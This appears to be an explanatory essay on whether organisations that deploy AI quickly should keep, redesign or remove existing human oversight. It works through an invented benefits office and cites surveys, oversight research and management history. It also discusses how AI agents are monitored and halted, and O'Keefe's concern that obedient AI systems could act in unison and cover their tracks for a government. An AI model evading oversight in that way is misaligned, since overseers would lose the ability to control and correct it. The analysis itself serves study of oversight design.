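# Whether organisations should keep existing human oversight when they deploy AI quickly

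## What existing oversight does and what the choices are

Human oversight is the work people do to check a process, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. Most organisations had some long before they used AI, such as reviewers who read case files, managers who approve payments, supervisors, auditors, and appeal routes for people who think a decision was wrong. An organisation's existing oversight structure is whatever oversight it had before it deployed an AI system. These structures often worked badly, but an organisation that wants to deploy AI quickly still has to decide what to do with its own, and people who have studied the question disagree.

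In an invented example, a benefits office decides claims for housing support. Caseworkers draft each decision, and ten reviewers check the drafts before any letter goes out. Each check takes 16 minutes, so a reviewer can check 30 drafts in an eight-hour day, and the office can issue at most 300 decisions a day. Each hour a reviewer spends on other work reduces that number by nearly four. The office is about to adopt an AI system that will read each claim and draft the decision in the caseworker's place.

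Real offices may have even less spare capacity. In *AI and Government Workers*, a study for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, Shorey (2025) reports that eligibility worker jobs had some of the highest vacancy rates in US public administration, and that staff felt burned out from covering for missing colleagues.

### The jobs the reviewers do

The reviewers do six different things, but their job description lists only one, checking drafts before issue. A manager who knows only about the checking will not plan for the other five.

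The reviewers' obvious job is to catch errors. For example, the AI system might draft a refusal because it treated a claimant's one-off back payment as regular monthly income, and the reviewer would check the payslip and correct the draft. An office can, in principle, measure how well reviewers do this. Suppose the system gets 15 of a day's 300 drafts wrong and the reviewers correct nine of them. Their detection rate, the share of the system's errors that they find and correct, is 60%, and six wrong letters go out.

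Authorising action is a separate job, even though the reviewer does it with the same click. The organisation sends no letters and pays no money until a reviewer approves the file. If the software starts misreading a new form, the reviewers can stop approving files.

Approval also makes a particular person responsible for a decision, provided it carries that person's name. When a claimant's lawyer asks why the office refused the claim, the file shows who decided, and that person has to explain. A shared team login could also authorise the letters, but nobody would have to answer for them. AI seems to blur responsibility in particular. In a survey of managers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 37% said AI had confused who owned a decision (Help Net Security, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). Adding people does not necessarily help. Gaube, Langer and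 colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, mapped who did what in a hiring case and found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two formally designated overseers.

Claimants who disagree with a letter can appeal, and a reviewer new to the case reopens the file. Appeals catch errors that checking missed, because claimants know things about their lives that are not in the file. But they catch these errors late, and people who do not understand the letter or lack the energy to fight it do not appeal.

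Reviewers also notice patterns across cases. One reviewer might get three claims in a week with rent receipts in the same handwriting. Another might mention over lunch that people have been putting their rent in the wrong box since the form changed. Each file looks fine on its own. Comparing notes like this is an unwritten function, meaning useful work that a structure does but that isn't in any job description or procedure.

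The office could lose the sixth job, training successors, even if it keeps all its reviewers. New reviewers are former caseworkers, who learned the rules by drafting decisions and seeing which ones reviewers sent back. Once the AI system does the drafting, nobody learns that way. In ten years the office may have reviewers who have never decided a claim from scratch. It will have lost its fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and records it would need to return to human operation if the AI system failed.

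Research definitions of oversight cover only part of this list. Gaube and colleagues define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Their definition includes correcting single decisions and studying aggregate results, which they would often assign to different people. But they also hold that oversight must be explicitly assigned and does not arise incidentally, so their definition excludes the remark over lunch, even though the office depends on it.

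### Review, sign-off, supervision and institutional oversight

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Human review means that a person examines a single output or decision and can change or stop it. A sign-off is a named person's approval, required before an action can go ahead. The benefits office combines the two, but either can easily happen without the other. A reviewer who clicks through 30 files unread has signed off on all of them without reviewing any. A colleague who reads outgoing letters and is allowed to pull one back is doing review, even if the letters don't need that colleague's approval.

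Supervision of a system in operation is another form of oversight, distinguished by what happens when nobody acts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate from a switch. A gate stops the process from producing a result until a person contributes, and they count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become. A switch lets a person stop or alter a system that otherwise runs by default. Suppose the office changes one setting, so that letters go out at five o'clock unless a reviewer objects. The screen would look much the same, but on a day when half the reviewers are ill, 150 letters would go out unread. Under the old setting, those claimants would have waited for their letters.

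Timing also matters within supervision. A supervisor can help a claimant only by stepping in before the letter takes effect, because a weekly review of the logs can improve only later letters. Baum and Laux add a further mode, in which people set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. For instance, the office might forbid the system to refuse any claim from a family with children. Baum and Laux think this mode could still work for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by taking their own actions, when the agents act too fast for anyone to watch.

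Organisations also need monitoring to know when to halt an agent. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders whose organisations use AI agents, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, but just over half applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

Each of these arrangements has a drawback. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requiring a person to approve each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching for exceptions preserves speed but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late.

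Institutional oversight controls whether and how an organisation uses a system, through prior justification, evidence, outside approval and audit. Green (2022), writing on government algorithms, proposes two stages. An agency must first justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The justification must then pass democratic review before the agency may adopt the system. Under this proposal, the director of the benefits office would have to publish trial results, including a measured detection rate. The city council, which would not review individual claims, would vote on those results before the office sent its first AI-drafted letter.

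### How such structures go wrong

Four faults in existing oversight matter most when an organisation deploys AI. Backlog usually appears first. If reviewers receive 330 drafts a day but can clear only 300, then after a year of 250 working days 7,500 drafts are waiting, which is five weeks' work for the whole office. Faster drafting makes the backlog worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at the AI developer Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck.

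Backlog in turn encourages approval without reading. If the AI system lets the office take in 600 claims a day, the same ten reviewers have eight minutes for each, and the record will show 600 approvals no matter what they skipped. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from its programming agent, which used to ask before each action by default. Most of the requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the number alone does not prove inattention. Users' 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans is more suggestive of inattention to the permission requests, although a plan also gives a person more to disagree with.

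Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or through it. A reviewer who reads the AI draft before the claimant's papers may keep the authority to sign off but no longer provide a separate opinion.

Reviewers can also rule inconsistently, which is unfair to claimants and makes the AI system harder to evaluate. The natural test is parallel running, in which the office runs the old and new processes on the same cases for a time and compares the results. If the AI system disagrees with the reviewers on 8% of files, but two reviewers also disagree with each other on 8%, the office cannot tell from the comparison whose decisions are wrong.

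Some rules have no traceable origin. The reviewers send back any lodger's claim that lacks a second letter from the landlord, and nobody remembers why. The reason may have been a fraud case twelve years ago, or a form that the office has since withdrawn. Whoever configures the AI system has to guess whether to include the rule.

### Keep, adapt, replace or remove

An oversight structure can do one job badly and another well. The office, for example, might have a poor detection rate but a good appeal route. Each of the four choices therefore affects the jobs differently.

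| Choice | What the benefits office does | What becomes of the other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Reviewers check and approve all 300 drafts, at 16 minutes each | They continue, except that nobody learns by drafting |
| Adapt | Reviewers check every refusal and a sample of the awards | They depend on how the office uses the hours it saves |
| Replace | An automated check and a small monitoring team take over, and the review posts end | Those that somebody wrote into the new design survive |
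| Remove | Letters go out as the AI system drafts them | Appeals continue, if the office still has staff to hear them |

Keeping the reviewers still changes their job, since they now check a machine's mistakes, which may not resemble a caseworker's. Adapting the review can take many forms. If 60 of the 300 daily drafts are refusals, and reviewers read all of those plus one in ten of the other 240, they read 84 files a day, which takes a little over 22 hours instead of 80. The office could use the remaining 58 hours for appeals and difficult claims, or it could cut staff by that amount, which is much closer to removing the review.

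### Why speed matters

Help Net Security reports that more than half of the 3,600 managers in the Vanson Bourne survey said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. EY found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action beforehand, and a separate later check passed about 50 cases a week to humans. Some firms are pulling back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share letting agents make certain changes to live software with only automated checks, or planning to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

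The faster an organisation removes existing oversight, the less time it has to learn what that oversight does. Suppose one claim in 20,000 contains something that only an experienced reviewer would catch, such as a forged court order. An office that decides 300 claims a day would receive one about every 67 working days. A two-week trial would cover 3,000 decisions and have an 86% chance of including no such claim, compared with about 2% for a full year. An office that lets its reviewers go after the short trial may conclude, in good faith, that they added nothing. It may also decide too early to learn from appeals. If claimants have three months to contest a decision, many appeals will not have arrived after six weeks.

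Shorey, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, describes an earlier automation project in which Indiana replaced in-person interviews by career caseworkers with online forms and a call centre for its health-coverage and food-assistance programmes. The new staff lacked the experience to judge complex calls, and millions of pages of documents overwhelmed them. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes.

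In a survey covered by Help Net Security, 46% of companies that deployed or scaled AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. These figures are managers' own accounts and do not establish that speed caused the problems. The pressure for speed will continue, because 87% of respondents wanted AI projects authorised faster. Of that group, 91% also wanted approval and monitoring to work better.

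### Where the positions part

Some people think organisations should keep existing oversight until its replacement has been shown to work. Others think they should redesign or remove it immediately, and a third group thinks human review of individual decisions is the wrong safeguard, whether old or new. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as the detection rate, which is the share of an AI system's errors that reviewers catch under their actual workloads.

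Another is how much review slows the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that meaningful oversight of general-purpose AI conflicts with the purpose of adopting it, because oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that adoption was supposed to free. In the benefits office, spending 16 minutes reviewing each file limits output to 300 files a day, however quickly the drafts arrive. Whether review is worth the delay depends partly on what organisations have lost when they removed it, and on whether they noticed in time to restore it. It also depends on whether an organisation can change review in stages, learning from each one, or whether a half-changed version would remove the old protection before the new one works.

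Better evidence would narrow all of these disputes, but it would not settle whether the manager who wants to end the reviewers' work or the one who wants to keep paying for it carries the burden of proof while the evidence is still thin.

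## The case for keeping existing oversight

People who want to keep existing oversight put the burden of proof on the manager who wants to end it. They can admit that the benefits office's reviewers are slow and miss errors, because their case rests on four other claims. They argue that existing oversight does useful work that nobody has written down, and that two checks catch more errors than one. They also argue that an organisation that lets its reviewers go may be unable to get them back, and that human officials can refuse an unlawful order.

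### Work that nobody wrote down

Chesterton's fence is the rule that people should understand a structure before removing it. It comes from a passage in the English writer G. K. Chesterton's book *The Thing* (1929), reprinted in The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*. In the passage, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells the first to go away and think. If the first comes back and can say what the fence is for, the second will reply, "I may allow you to destroy it."

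In a shorter version, which John F. Kennedy attributed to Chesterton in a 1945 notebook, the reformer instead has to find out why somebody put the fence up. The benefits office might discover that a manager began demanding a second landlord's letter from lodgers after a fraud case twelve years ago, but still not know whether the letter does any good now.

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1957) argued that people's motives for a practice and its consequences vary independently. He called a helpful consequence a manifest function if people intended it, and a latent function if they neither intended nor recognised it. His main example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, but it brings scattered members of the group together for a common activity, which may strengthen the group's identity. An observer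 who considers only whether it produces rain will attribute its survival to superstition or inertia.

Merton's other example is closer to a trial of an AI system. Researchers at the Western Electric company's Hawthorne works spent about two and a half years testing whether better lighting raised workers' output. Output rose both in the groups whose lighting changed and in the control group. The researchers only later asked how being in an experiment had affected the workers' relations with each other and with the people running the test room. A benefits office that measures only its reviewers' detection rate could make the same mistake, because it would learn how well they check drafts but nothing about the rent receipts in matching handwriting.

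Unwritten functions are a slightly wider category than Merton's latent ones, since the reviewers may know that they compare notes over lunch, even though the manager planning the new system doesn't. Caseworkers' help with applications is easy to overlook in the same way. According to the Roosevelt Institute study by Shorey, offices automate benefits enrolment partly by having applicants type in their own information and scan their own documents, which caseworkers used to help them do. The office's accounts show a saving, but some of the work has moved to applicants, who aren't paid for it and may do it badly.

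Critics can answer that this way of thinking protects anything old. Anyone who looks hard enough can find a use for any procedure, and status quo bias already leads people to prefer an arrangement because it exists. Merton largely agreed with the critics' premise. In *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he called it premature to hold that every element of a culture must have a function. A practice can help some groups and harm others in the same society, and a different arrangement can often serve the same function. Muller adds in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that latent functions can themselves be harmful. At their lunches, the reviewers might spread unfounded suspicion of everyone who lives on one housing estate as easily as useful warnings about a confusing form.

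A defender of oversight can accept all of this, because Chesterton's rule only requires the reformer to investigate. The office could have someone sit with the reviewers for a month and record each question they raise that no procedure requires, and what came of it. If the lunches turn out to have exposed three badly designed forms, the office could replace the lunches with a weekly meeting of the people who hear appeals. That would preserve the useful work without the ten posts.

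A month is too short to find everything, though. Like the two-week trial, it would probably miss a rare case such as the forged court order. Old case files and appeal records cover a longer period and take little effort to search. But they contain only what somebody thought worth recording, so the investigation will always leave some doubt about rare cases.

### Two checks instead of one

The political scientist Martin Landau disputed managers' usual view that duplicated work is waste in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), a paper on public administration. He opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder. The pilot later explained that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concludes that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, meaning that it has more than one way of doing what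 it must do.

Landau asked whether an organisation could be more reliable than any of its parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he cited the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that enough redundancy can make a system of unreliable units as reliable as its designer likes. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the designer adds units. Landau also warned that adding units raises the price, and that a system that almost never fails may cost too much to build.

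How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a reviewer and an automated check each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the reviewer misses 100. If the automated check's misses are independent of the reviewer's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 10 errors (1%) get through. If it misses exactly the same errors as the reviewer, it catches none of the 100, and 10% of errors still get through even though the office pays for two checks. The engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, in *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, calls this algebra "deceptively simple" because multiplying the two failure rates is correct only when the failures are independent.

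Most pairs of checks fall in between. Reviewers cannot spot some errors from the file alone, for instance because the claimant's payslip is missing from it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 errors are of this kind, and each check independently misses 50 of the remaining 950.

| How the misses overlap | Errors past one check | Past two checks | Past three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |
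| Half of each check's misses are errors no check can see | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| Every check misses the same errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, the second check removes almost everything that checking can remove, so the third adds almost nothing. Brooker (2023) describes the same limit for servers. In a simple model, adding servers makes a service much more dependable, but if they are all in one data centre, the service can never be more available than that data centre.

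The office also has less redundancy than you might expect from ten reviewers. In work on military planning, Blanken and Lepore distinguish true redundancy from expanded capacity. The ten reviewers mostly add capacity, because each file is read by only one of them. The office's redundancy comes from its successive stages, in which a caseworker drafts the letter, a reviewer checks it and an appeal reopens the case. When the AI system takes over the drafting, the reviewer becomes the only person who sees most files before the letter goes out.

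Critics of Landau's argument think real checks fail together too often for the table's first row to be a fair guide. A reviewer who reads the AI draft before the payslip may adopt the draft's mistake, and an automated check built on the same model as the drafting system may misread the payslip in the same way. Acquisition Talk's *Counterarguments to acquisition reform* (2018) describes this problem in weapons research, where organisations with similar cultures produce similar designs that fail in similar ways. It adds that competing teams may take greater risks because each assumes another is pursuing the safe option.

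People can also slacken when they know that somebody else will check. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work took agencies' behaviour as given, whereas agencies choose how much effort to make and may want different things from the politicians who direct them. The loss could be large. If two independent checkers would each catch 90% of errors working alone, but each catches only 70% when there are two, together they miss 9%, compared with 10% for one checker working alone.

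Landau's defenders can reply that these are reasons to choose checks that differ from each other, and existing reviewers probably differ from an AI system more than a second AI system would. The reviewers learned the work from paper files and claimants, and they get tired or bored, unlike software. The pilot in Landau's story also survived by using other parts of the aircraft, which did not share the rudder's fault. This reply holds only if the reviewers form their own view before they see the draft. The office can test it by planting known errors in a batch of files and counting how many the reviewers catch among those the automated check missed. The reviewers' overall detection rate is not enough, because it includes errors that the automated check also caught.

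Even a mediocre second check can also help an organisation detect errors. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), argues that an organisation with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect error at all. If the reviewer's decision on a claim differs from the AI system's, at least one of them is wrong, and the office knows to check the claim. An office with only the AI system would have to wait for an appeal to discover the error.

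### Keeping the option of going back

Landau also advised organisations that don't yet know which method works to run several competing methods at once and keep them separate. He reasoned that a plan becomes an experiment as soon as it takes effect, and that nobody can tell whether it was the best choice without something to compare it with. He called fixing on one solution too early "the height of folly". Acquisition Talk applies this to the F-35 fighter, for which the US defence department committed to a single programme over decades and so had no alternative to judge the results against.

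Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Keeping the reviewers has option value if the office is unsure whether it will need them and would find them hard to replace.

A simple model compares removing the reviewers today with keeping them for one more year. Let *C* be the expense of keeping them for that year plus the harm done by slower decisions. Let *L* be the loss if the office removes them and then turns out to need them, *p* the chance that it does need them, and *r* the chance that a year's experience would reveal the need. Removing them today has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Keeping them has an expected loss of *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, because the office may not discover the need during the year and would then remove them anyway. Keeping them therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater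 than *C*.

Suppose the ten reviewers cost $500,000 a year, and that cutting them by mistake would cost $3 million, counting both rebuilding the team and the harm to claimants in the meantime. If the office is certain to learn within the year whether it needs the reviewers, it should keep them whenever it thinks the chance of needing them is more than about 17%. If it has only an even chance of learning this, the threshold doubles to 33%. If slow decisions also do $400,000 of harm over the year, the threshold rises to 60%. If the office keeps its reviewers but never studies what they do, its chance of learning, *r*, is zero, and option value gives it no reason to keep them.

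The model depends heavily on *L*, and some evidence suggests that *L* can be high. In Indiana, many of the state employees who had to correct the call centre's mistakes burned out and left the profession, according to the Roosevelt Institute study. The state had not planned to lose these experienced people. Hiring was also difficult across the American public sector. State and local governments had twice as many openings as hires in November 2023, and in states such as Hawaii one in four public sector jobs was vacant. These figures describe the recovery from the pandemic, and an employer in another year or country might hire more easily. But having plenty of applicants would not help much if the office needed people who had decided claims by hand.

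Dependence on a supplier raises the possible loss further. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that the company behind a system may go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. They add that a government that cannot do without the system could be blackmailed. They want public bodies to keep enough employees to absorb crises and staff turnover without losing institutional knowledge.

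Organisations that keep a review with the option of removing it later may never remove it. Reviewers whose jobs depend on the review will find reasons to extend it, and they also know the most about its unwritten functions. Merton thought a practice could survive because it served a subgroup powerful enough to maintain it by coercion or persuasion. He also argued, according to EBSCO's summary of his work on bureaucracy, that officials can become so absorbed in their own procedures that they alienate the people they serve. Reviewers who were meant to stay temporarily could therefore stay permanently without anyone deciding that they should.

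Defenders can address part of this by having the office set an end date and a test before the extra year begins, and by having someone whose job does not depend on the result run the test. Claimants' advisers and the people who hear appeals could report what the reviewers catch, so the office would not have to rely on the reviewers' own account. The managers who bought the AI system need the same scrutiny, because they too have a reputation to protect and will be inclined to read a quiet first month as success. Still, a strong union or a nervous director could extend any deadline, and the model above holds only for an office that would act on what it learned.

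### Officials who can refuse

The fourth claim is that human reviewers are a check on orders that are wrong in themselves. Suppose the director of the benefits office wants to refuse every claim from a district that voted against the mayor. An AI system would need only one change to its instructions, but ten human reviewers would all have to go along with the order, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. With 100 reviewers, the chance would be over 99%.

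O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that soldiers and civil servants in the US executive branch are a significant check on the president. Their values and interests differ from the president's to some degree, and they have their own duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, which gives them good personal reasons to resist an abuse. A government could build AI systems that always obey. These systems would not fear prosecution or worry about their careers, and they could act in unison at great speed while covering their tracks.

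O'Keefe acknowledges that human officials can be wicked too, but one bad official can do only limited damage, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. He imagines a system that combines data from many agencies, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but a malicious government could also use it against political opponents and spare allies. Defendants would struggle to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

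Schmitz and Bryson raise a similar concern, drawing on the theory of bureaucracy. They argue that holding someone responsible works only if that person responds to penalties, and that people do so because they value their time, freedom and rank. But an operator can rewrite or delete whatever makes an AI system respond to a penalty. An organisation that treats the system as the responsible party creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a structure in which responsibility disappears. They also draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that a civil service is stable partly because its members have different moral outlooks. These differences let officials correct one another, question instructions and blow the whistle, and many identical AI systems would lack them.

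Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for introducing AI. People must remain accountable for every decision that the system affects, and they must be able to verify that its outputs are correct. The system must also not weaken either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are to carry out legislation faithfully and to keep the state stable and capable over the long term. Naming a reviewer does not automatically satisfy the first condition. They require the accountable person to have real discretion and something to lose, since otherwise the organisation has merely found someone to blame.

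Much of history suggests that officials obey. Schmitz and Bryson themselves cite the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal civil servant carries out orders as if he agreed with them and in return takes little or no blame. They also warn that a strong bureaucracy can help a new government with evil aims quickly change a state's course. Australian officials kept Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, running for years. The 5% in the example above is also right only if each reviewer decides independently, and ten colleagues with the same boss and the same worries about their mortgages may all keep quiet. Refusal therefore has the same weakness as Landau's checks, which is that people who share a reason to fail tend to fail together.

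Defenders of human oversight need to show only that an official will sometimes refuse an abusive order and that an obedient AI system won't. Even officials who obey can slow an abuse down and testify about it later. A ruler who needs thousands of people to cooperate also has to worry in advance about which of them will talk. This argument seems right for prosecutions and domestic intelligence, where abuse is most dangerous. It is much weaker for an office processing housing claims, where a clear rule, a complete log and a working appeal route might protect claimants better than the conscience of an official with 16 minutes per file.

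Independent officials can also obstruct a lawful policy they dislike. A reviewer who thinks a new benefit cut is cruel can lose files or read the rules generously, and voters who chose the cut can legitimately complain. Schmitz and Bryson accept that faithful execution of the law and long-term stability can conflict. But they think most public organisations are inefficient enough that they could improve one without harming the other, and they reject calls to keep AI out of bureaucracies.

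O'Keefe wants Congress to prohibit AI by default in certain sensitive areas of government, such as criminal investigation and domestic military deployment, and to approve individual systems there by ordinary legislation. The president would submit a detailed proposal covering the system's safeguards, its test results and who may operate it. Congress could attach conditions, including an expiry date. This remedy does not require keeping the officials either, because it would replace the check that automation removes with institutional oversight. O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked and unpopular Congress may do the job badly, and he proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts. If Congress failed even with that help, the country would have no working replacement for the check it had removed.

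### What a manager would have to show

Together these claims support placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove oversight, and a manager can meet it. The manager of the benefits office would say who will do each of the reviewers' six jobs after they leave, including those missing from their job description. The manager would also plant errors to test how many mistakes only the reviewers catch, make a realistic plan for returning to human decisions if the AI system failed, and name someone outside the director's control who could stop an unlawful instruction. If the manager does all this, anyone who still objects to the removal should have to identify a specific function that the plan has missed.

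How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom. Ending review of small awards, which the office can correct later, should require less evidence than ending review of refusals, which may cause a family to lose its home. Keeping the old structure also harms people. If 7,500 claimants are waiting for a decision because the reviewers cannot keep up, anyone arguing for delay has to count the harm of making them wait while the office spends a year gathering perfect evidence.

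Chesterton's rule also needs a limit, which he did not give. Taken literally, it would keep a useless fence forever, because nobody could name a use for it. For example, the reviewers require a second letter from lodgers. If the office searches its fraud files, asks its longest-serving staff and runs a few hundred claims without the letter, and still finds no use for it, the office has looked hard enough to drop the requirement, even if nobody ever learns why it was introduced.

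## The case for redesigning or removing it

People who want to redesign or remove existing oversight think the manager of the benefits office should have to justify keeping its reviewers. They argue that the review suited a slower office and will cancel most of the gains from the AI system. Some would replace it with a better check, and others would end it.

### Ford's clerks and the factory belts

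The management consultant Michael Hammer made this argument about ordinary computers in *Reengineering Work* (1990). He complained that companies used computers to speed up procedures designed for paper, and urged them to "stop paving the cow paths". His alternative, which he called reengineering, was to work out what a process is for and then design a new one from scratch.

His main example is the department that paid Ford's suppliers. In the early 1980s it employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers hoped that new computer systems would let them cut about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did the same job. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as big as it should be.

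Ford's clerks spent most of their time on mismatches. Every purchase produced an order, a receipt from the loading dock and an invoice from the supplier, and a clerk had to match 14 items of information across the three before Ford paid. If any items didn't match, the clerk held the payment and investigated. Ford stopped using invoices. Buyers entered each order in a shared database, and the clerk at the dock checked the delivery against it and sent back anything Ford had not ordered. The computer then matched three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the cheque. Ford needed 75% fewer people where it introduced the new process.

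Hammer concluded from this that organisations should build control into a process instead of paying separate people to watch it. Ford still had a gate, because it paid nothing without a matching receipt. But the main check now happened at the dock, where somebody could look at the goods.

He also describes an insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, where an application went through up to 30 steps and 19 people and typically took five to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, who used software and could consult specialists, and the average fell to between two and five days. Another insurer estimated that an application took 22 days to process but that people worked on it for only 17 minutes. If AI had done that work instantly, the customer would still have waited about 22 days.

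The benefits office might start a redesign with the error most familiar to its reviewers, in which the AI system mistakes a one-off back payment for monthly income. The claim form could include a question about whether any payment was a one-off, and the office could block the software from drafting a decision until the claimant had answered it. That would prevent many of the errors that reviewers now spend 16 minutes a file looking for.

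Hammer chose his examples because they had succeeded, and he earned his living from this kind of advice. Ford's problem was also easier than the benefits office's, because a computer can compare two part numbers but may not be able to tell whether a lodger's tenancy is genuine.

Economic historians describe a similar pattern with electric motors. According to History News Network's account of work by the economist Paul David, one huge engine drove a steam-powered factory's whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. David (1990) found that around 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened, electricity supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Its share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

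A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor kept its old belts and floors. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, follows the later change to separate motors on individual machines. This saved energy, but the greater benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply only after the First World War, and connect this to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* similarly advises companies to rethink the whole workflow when they adopt AI agents, because adding an agent to the old one tends to disappoint.

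The comparison with reviewers is imperfect, because a drive belt only carried power, while reviewers are there partly to stop things going wrong. The history also gives little support for moving quickly, since factory owners took decades to find the better layout.

### Rules that harden on the way down

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, explains why old procedures in government are often worse than anyone intended. She argues that a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down a hierarchy. Each level makes the guidance from above more specific and more cautious, until the staff at the bottom have a fixed procedure and no room for judgement.

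Her first example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which gives US government technology teams a menu of about 300 security controls. A competent team should pick the ones that fit its project, but teams often have to implement all 300. This can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing.

Sign-offs make it hard to shorten the list of controls. Managers at several levels must approve a launch, and few have the expertise to tell which controls matter. Compliance officers know they will be blamed if something goes wrong after a team skips a control, but not if keeping it wastes a month. One refusal is also enough to block a shorter list. If five people must approve it and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is only 33%.

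Hiring rules have become rigid in the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, and the team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. Human resources staff rejected him because they could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description. The law behind the procedure was supposed to make agencies hire on merit. Cable got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

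Pahlka expected the same to happen to safeguards on AI. She was writing about President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which called for public consultation, studies of AI's effects on different groups, and rights to appeal or opt out. She thought each requirement was reasonable on paper, but federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time the technology would be long out of date. She also asked how anyone could opt out of the postal service's handwriting recognition, which has read addresses since the 1960s.

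Adding an AI system to a procedure that has become stricter than the law requires could make that procedure permanent. Suppose housing law requires lodgers to provide reasonable evidence of a tenancy. The ministry's guidance suggests a landlord's letter, the office's manual requires one, and the reviewers began to ask for two after a fraud case. An experienced reviewer might still waive the second letter for a lodger whose landlord had just died. An AI system configured from the reviewers' past decisions might refuse that claim, and once the reviewers had left, nobody in the office would remember that the law had never required two letters.

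This is awkward for people who rely on Chesterton's rule. An investigator who asked why the requirement existed would find a sensible law, sensible guidance and an understandable worry about fraud, but nobody ever decided that lodgers with one letter should go without support. The office would learn more by comparing the procedure with what the law requires than by asking where each step came from.

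The cascade could also undermine plans to redesign oversight. A new rule requiring reviewers to concentrate on risky claims would pass through the same anxious managers and might reach reviewers as an instruction to check everything. Pahlka accepts that government needs constraints on AI and says loosening them too far would be neither practical nor desirable. She mainly wants more staff who understand the technology and have permission to use their judgement. An office that dismissed its most experienced people to save money would go against her recommendation.

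Others are more hopeful that AI can remove bureaucratic obstacles. *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that delay is itself a serious harm and that politicians lack the will to fix it. It cites environmental reviews that can take six years and 11.3 million visa and immigration applications awaiting a decision. In San Francisco, the city and a Stanford University laboratory used an AI tool to search nearly 16 million words of municipal code for obsolete reporting duties. They found 528 mandatory reports and marked 140 for elimination. Honolulu introduced a system to catch mistakes and omissions in residential permit applications, and completion times fell by 70%.

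These examples support redesign better than removal. San Francisco's tool produced a list for people to act on, and the Cato Institute says that reform of this kind would still need human approval. A system that tells applicants about a missing document helps the official who decides but doesn't replace them. It is also unclear from the article how much of Honolulu's improvement came from the software rather than from other changes made at the same time.

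### Nine hundred drafts and ten reviewers

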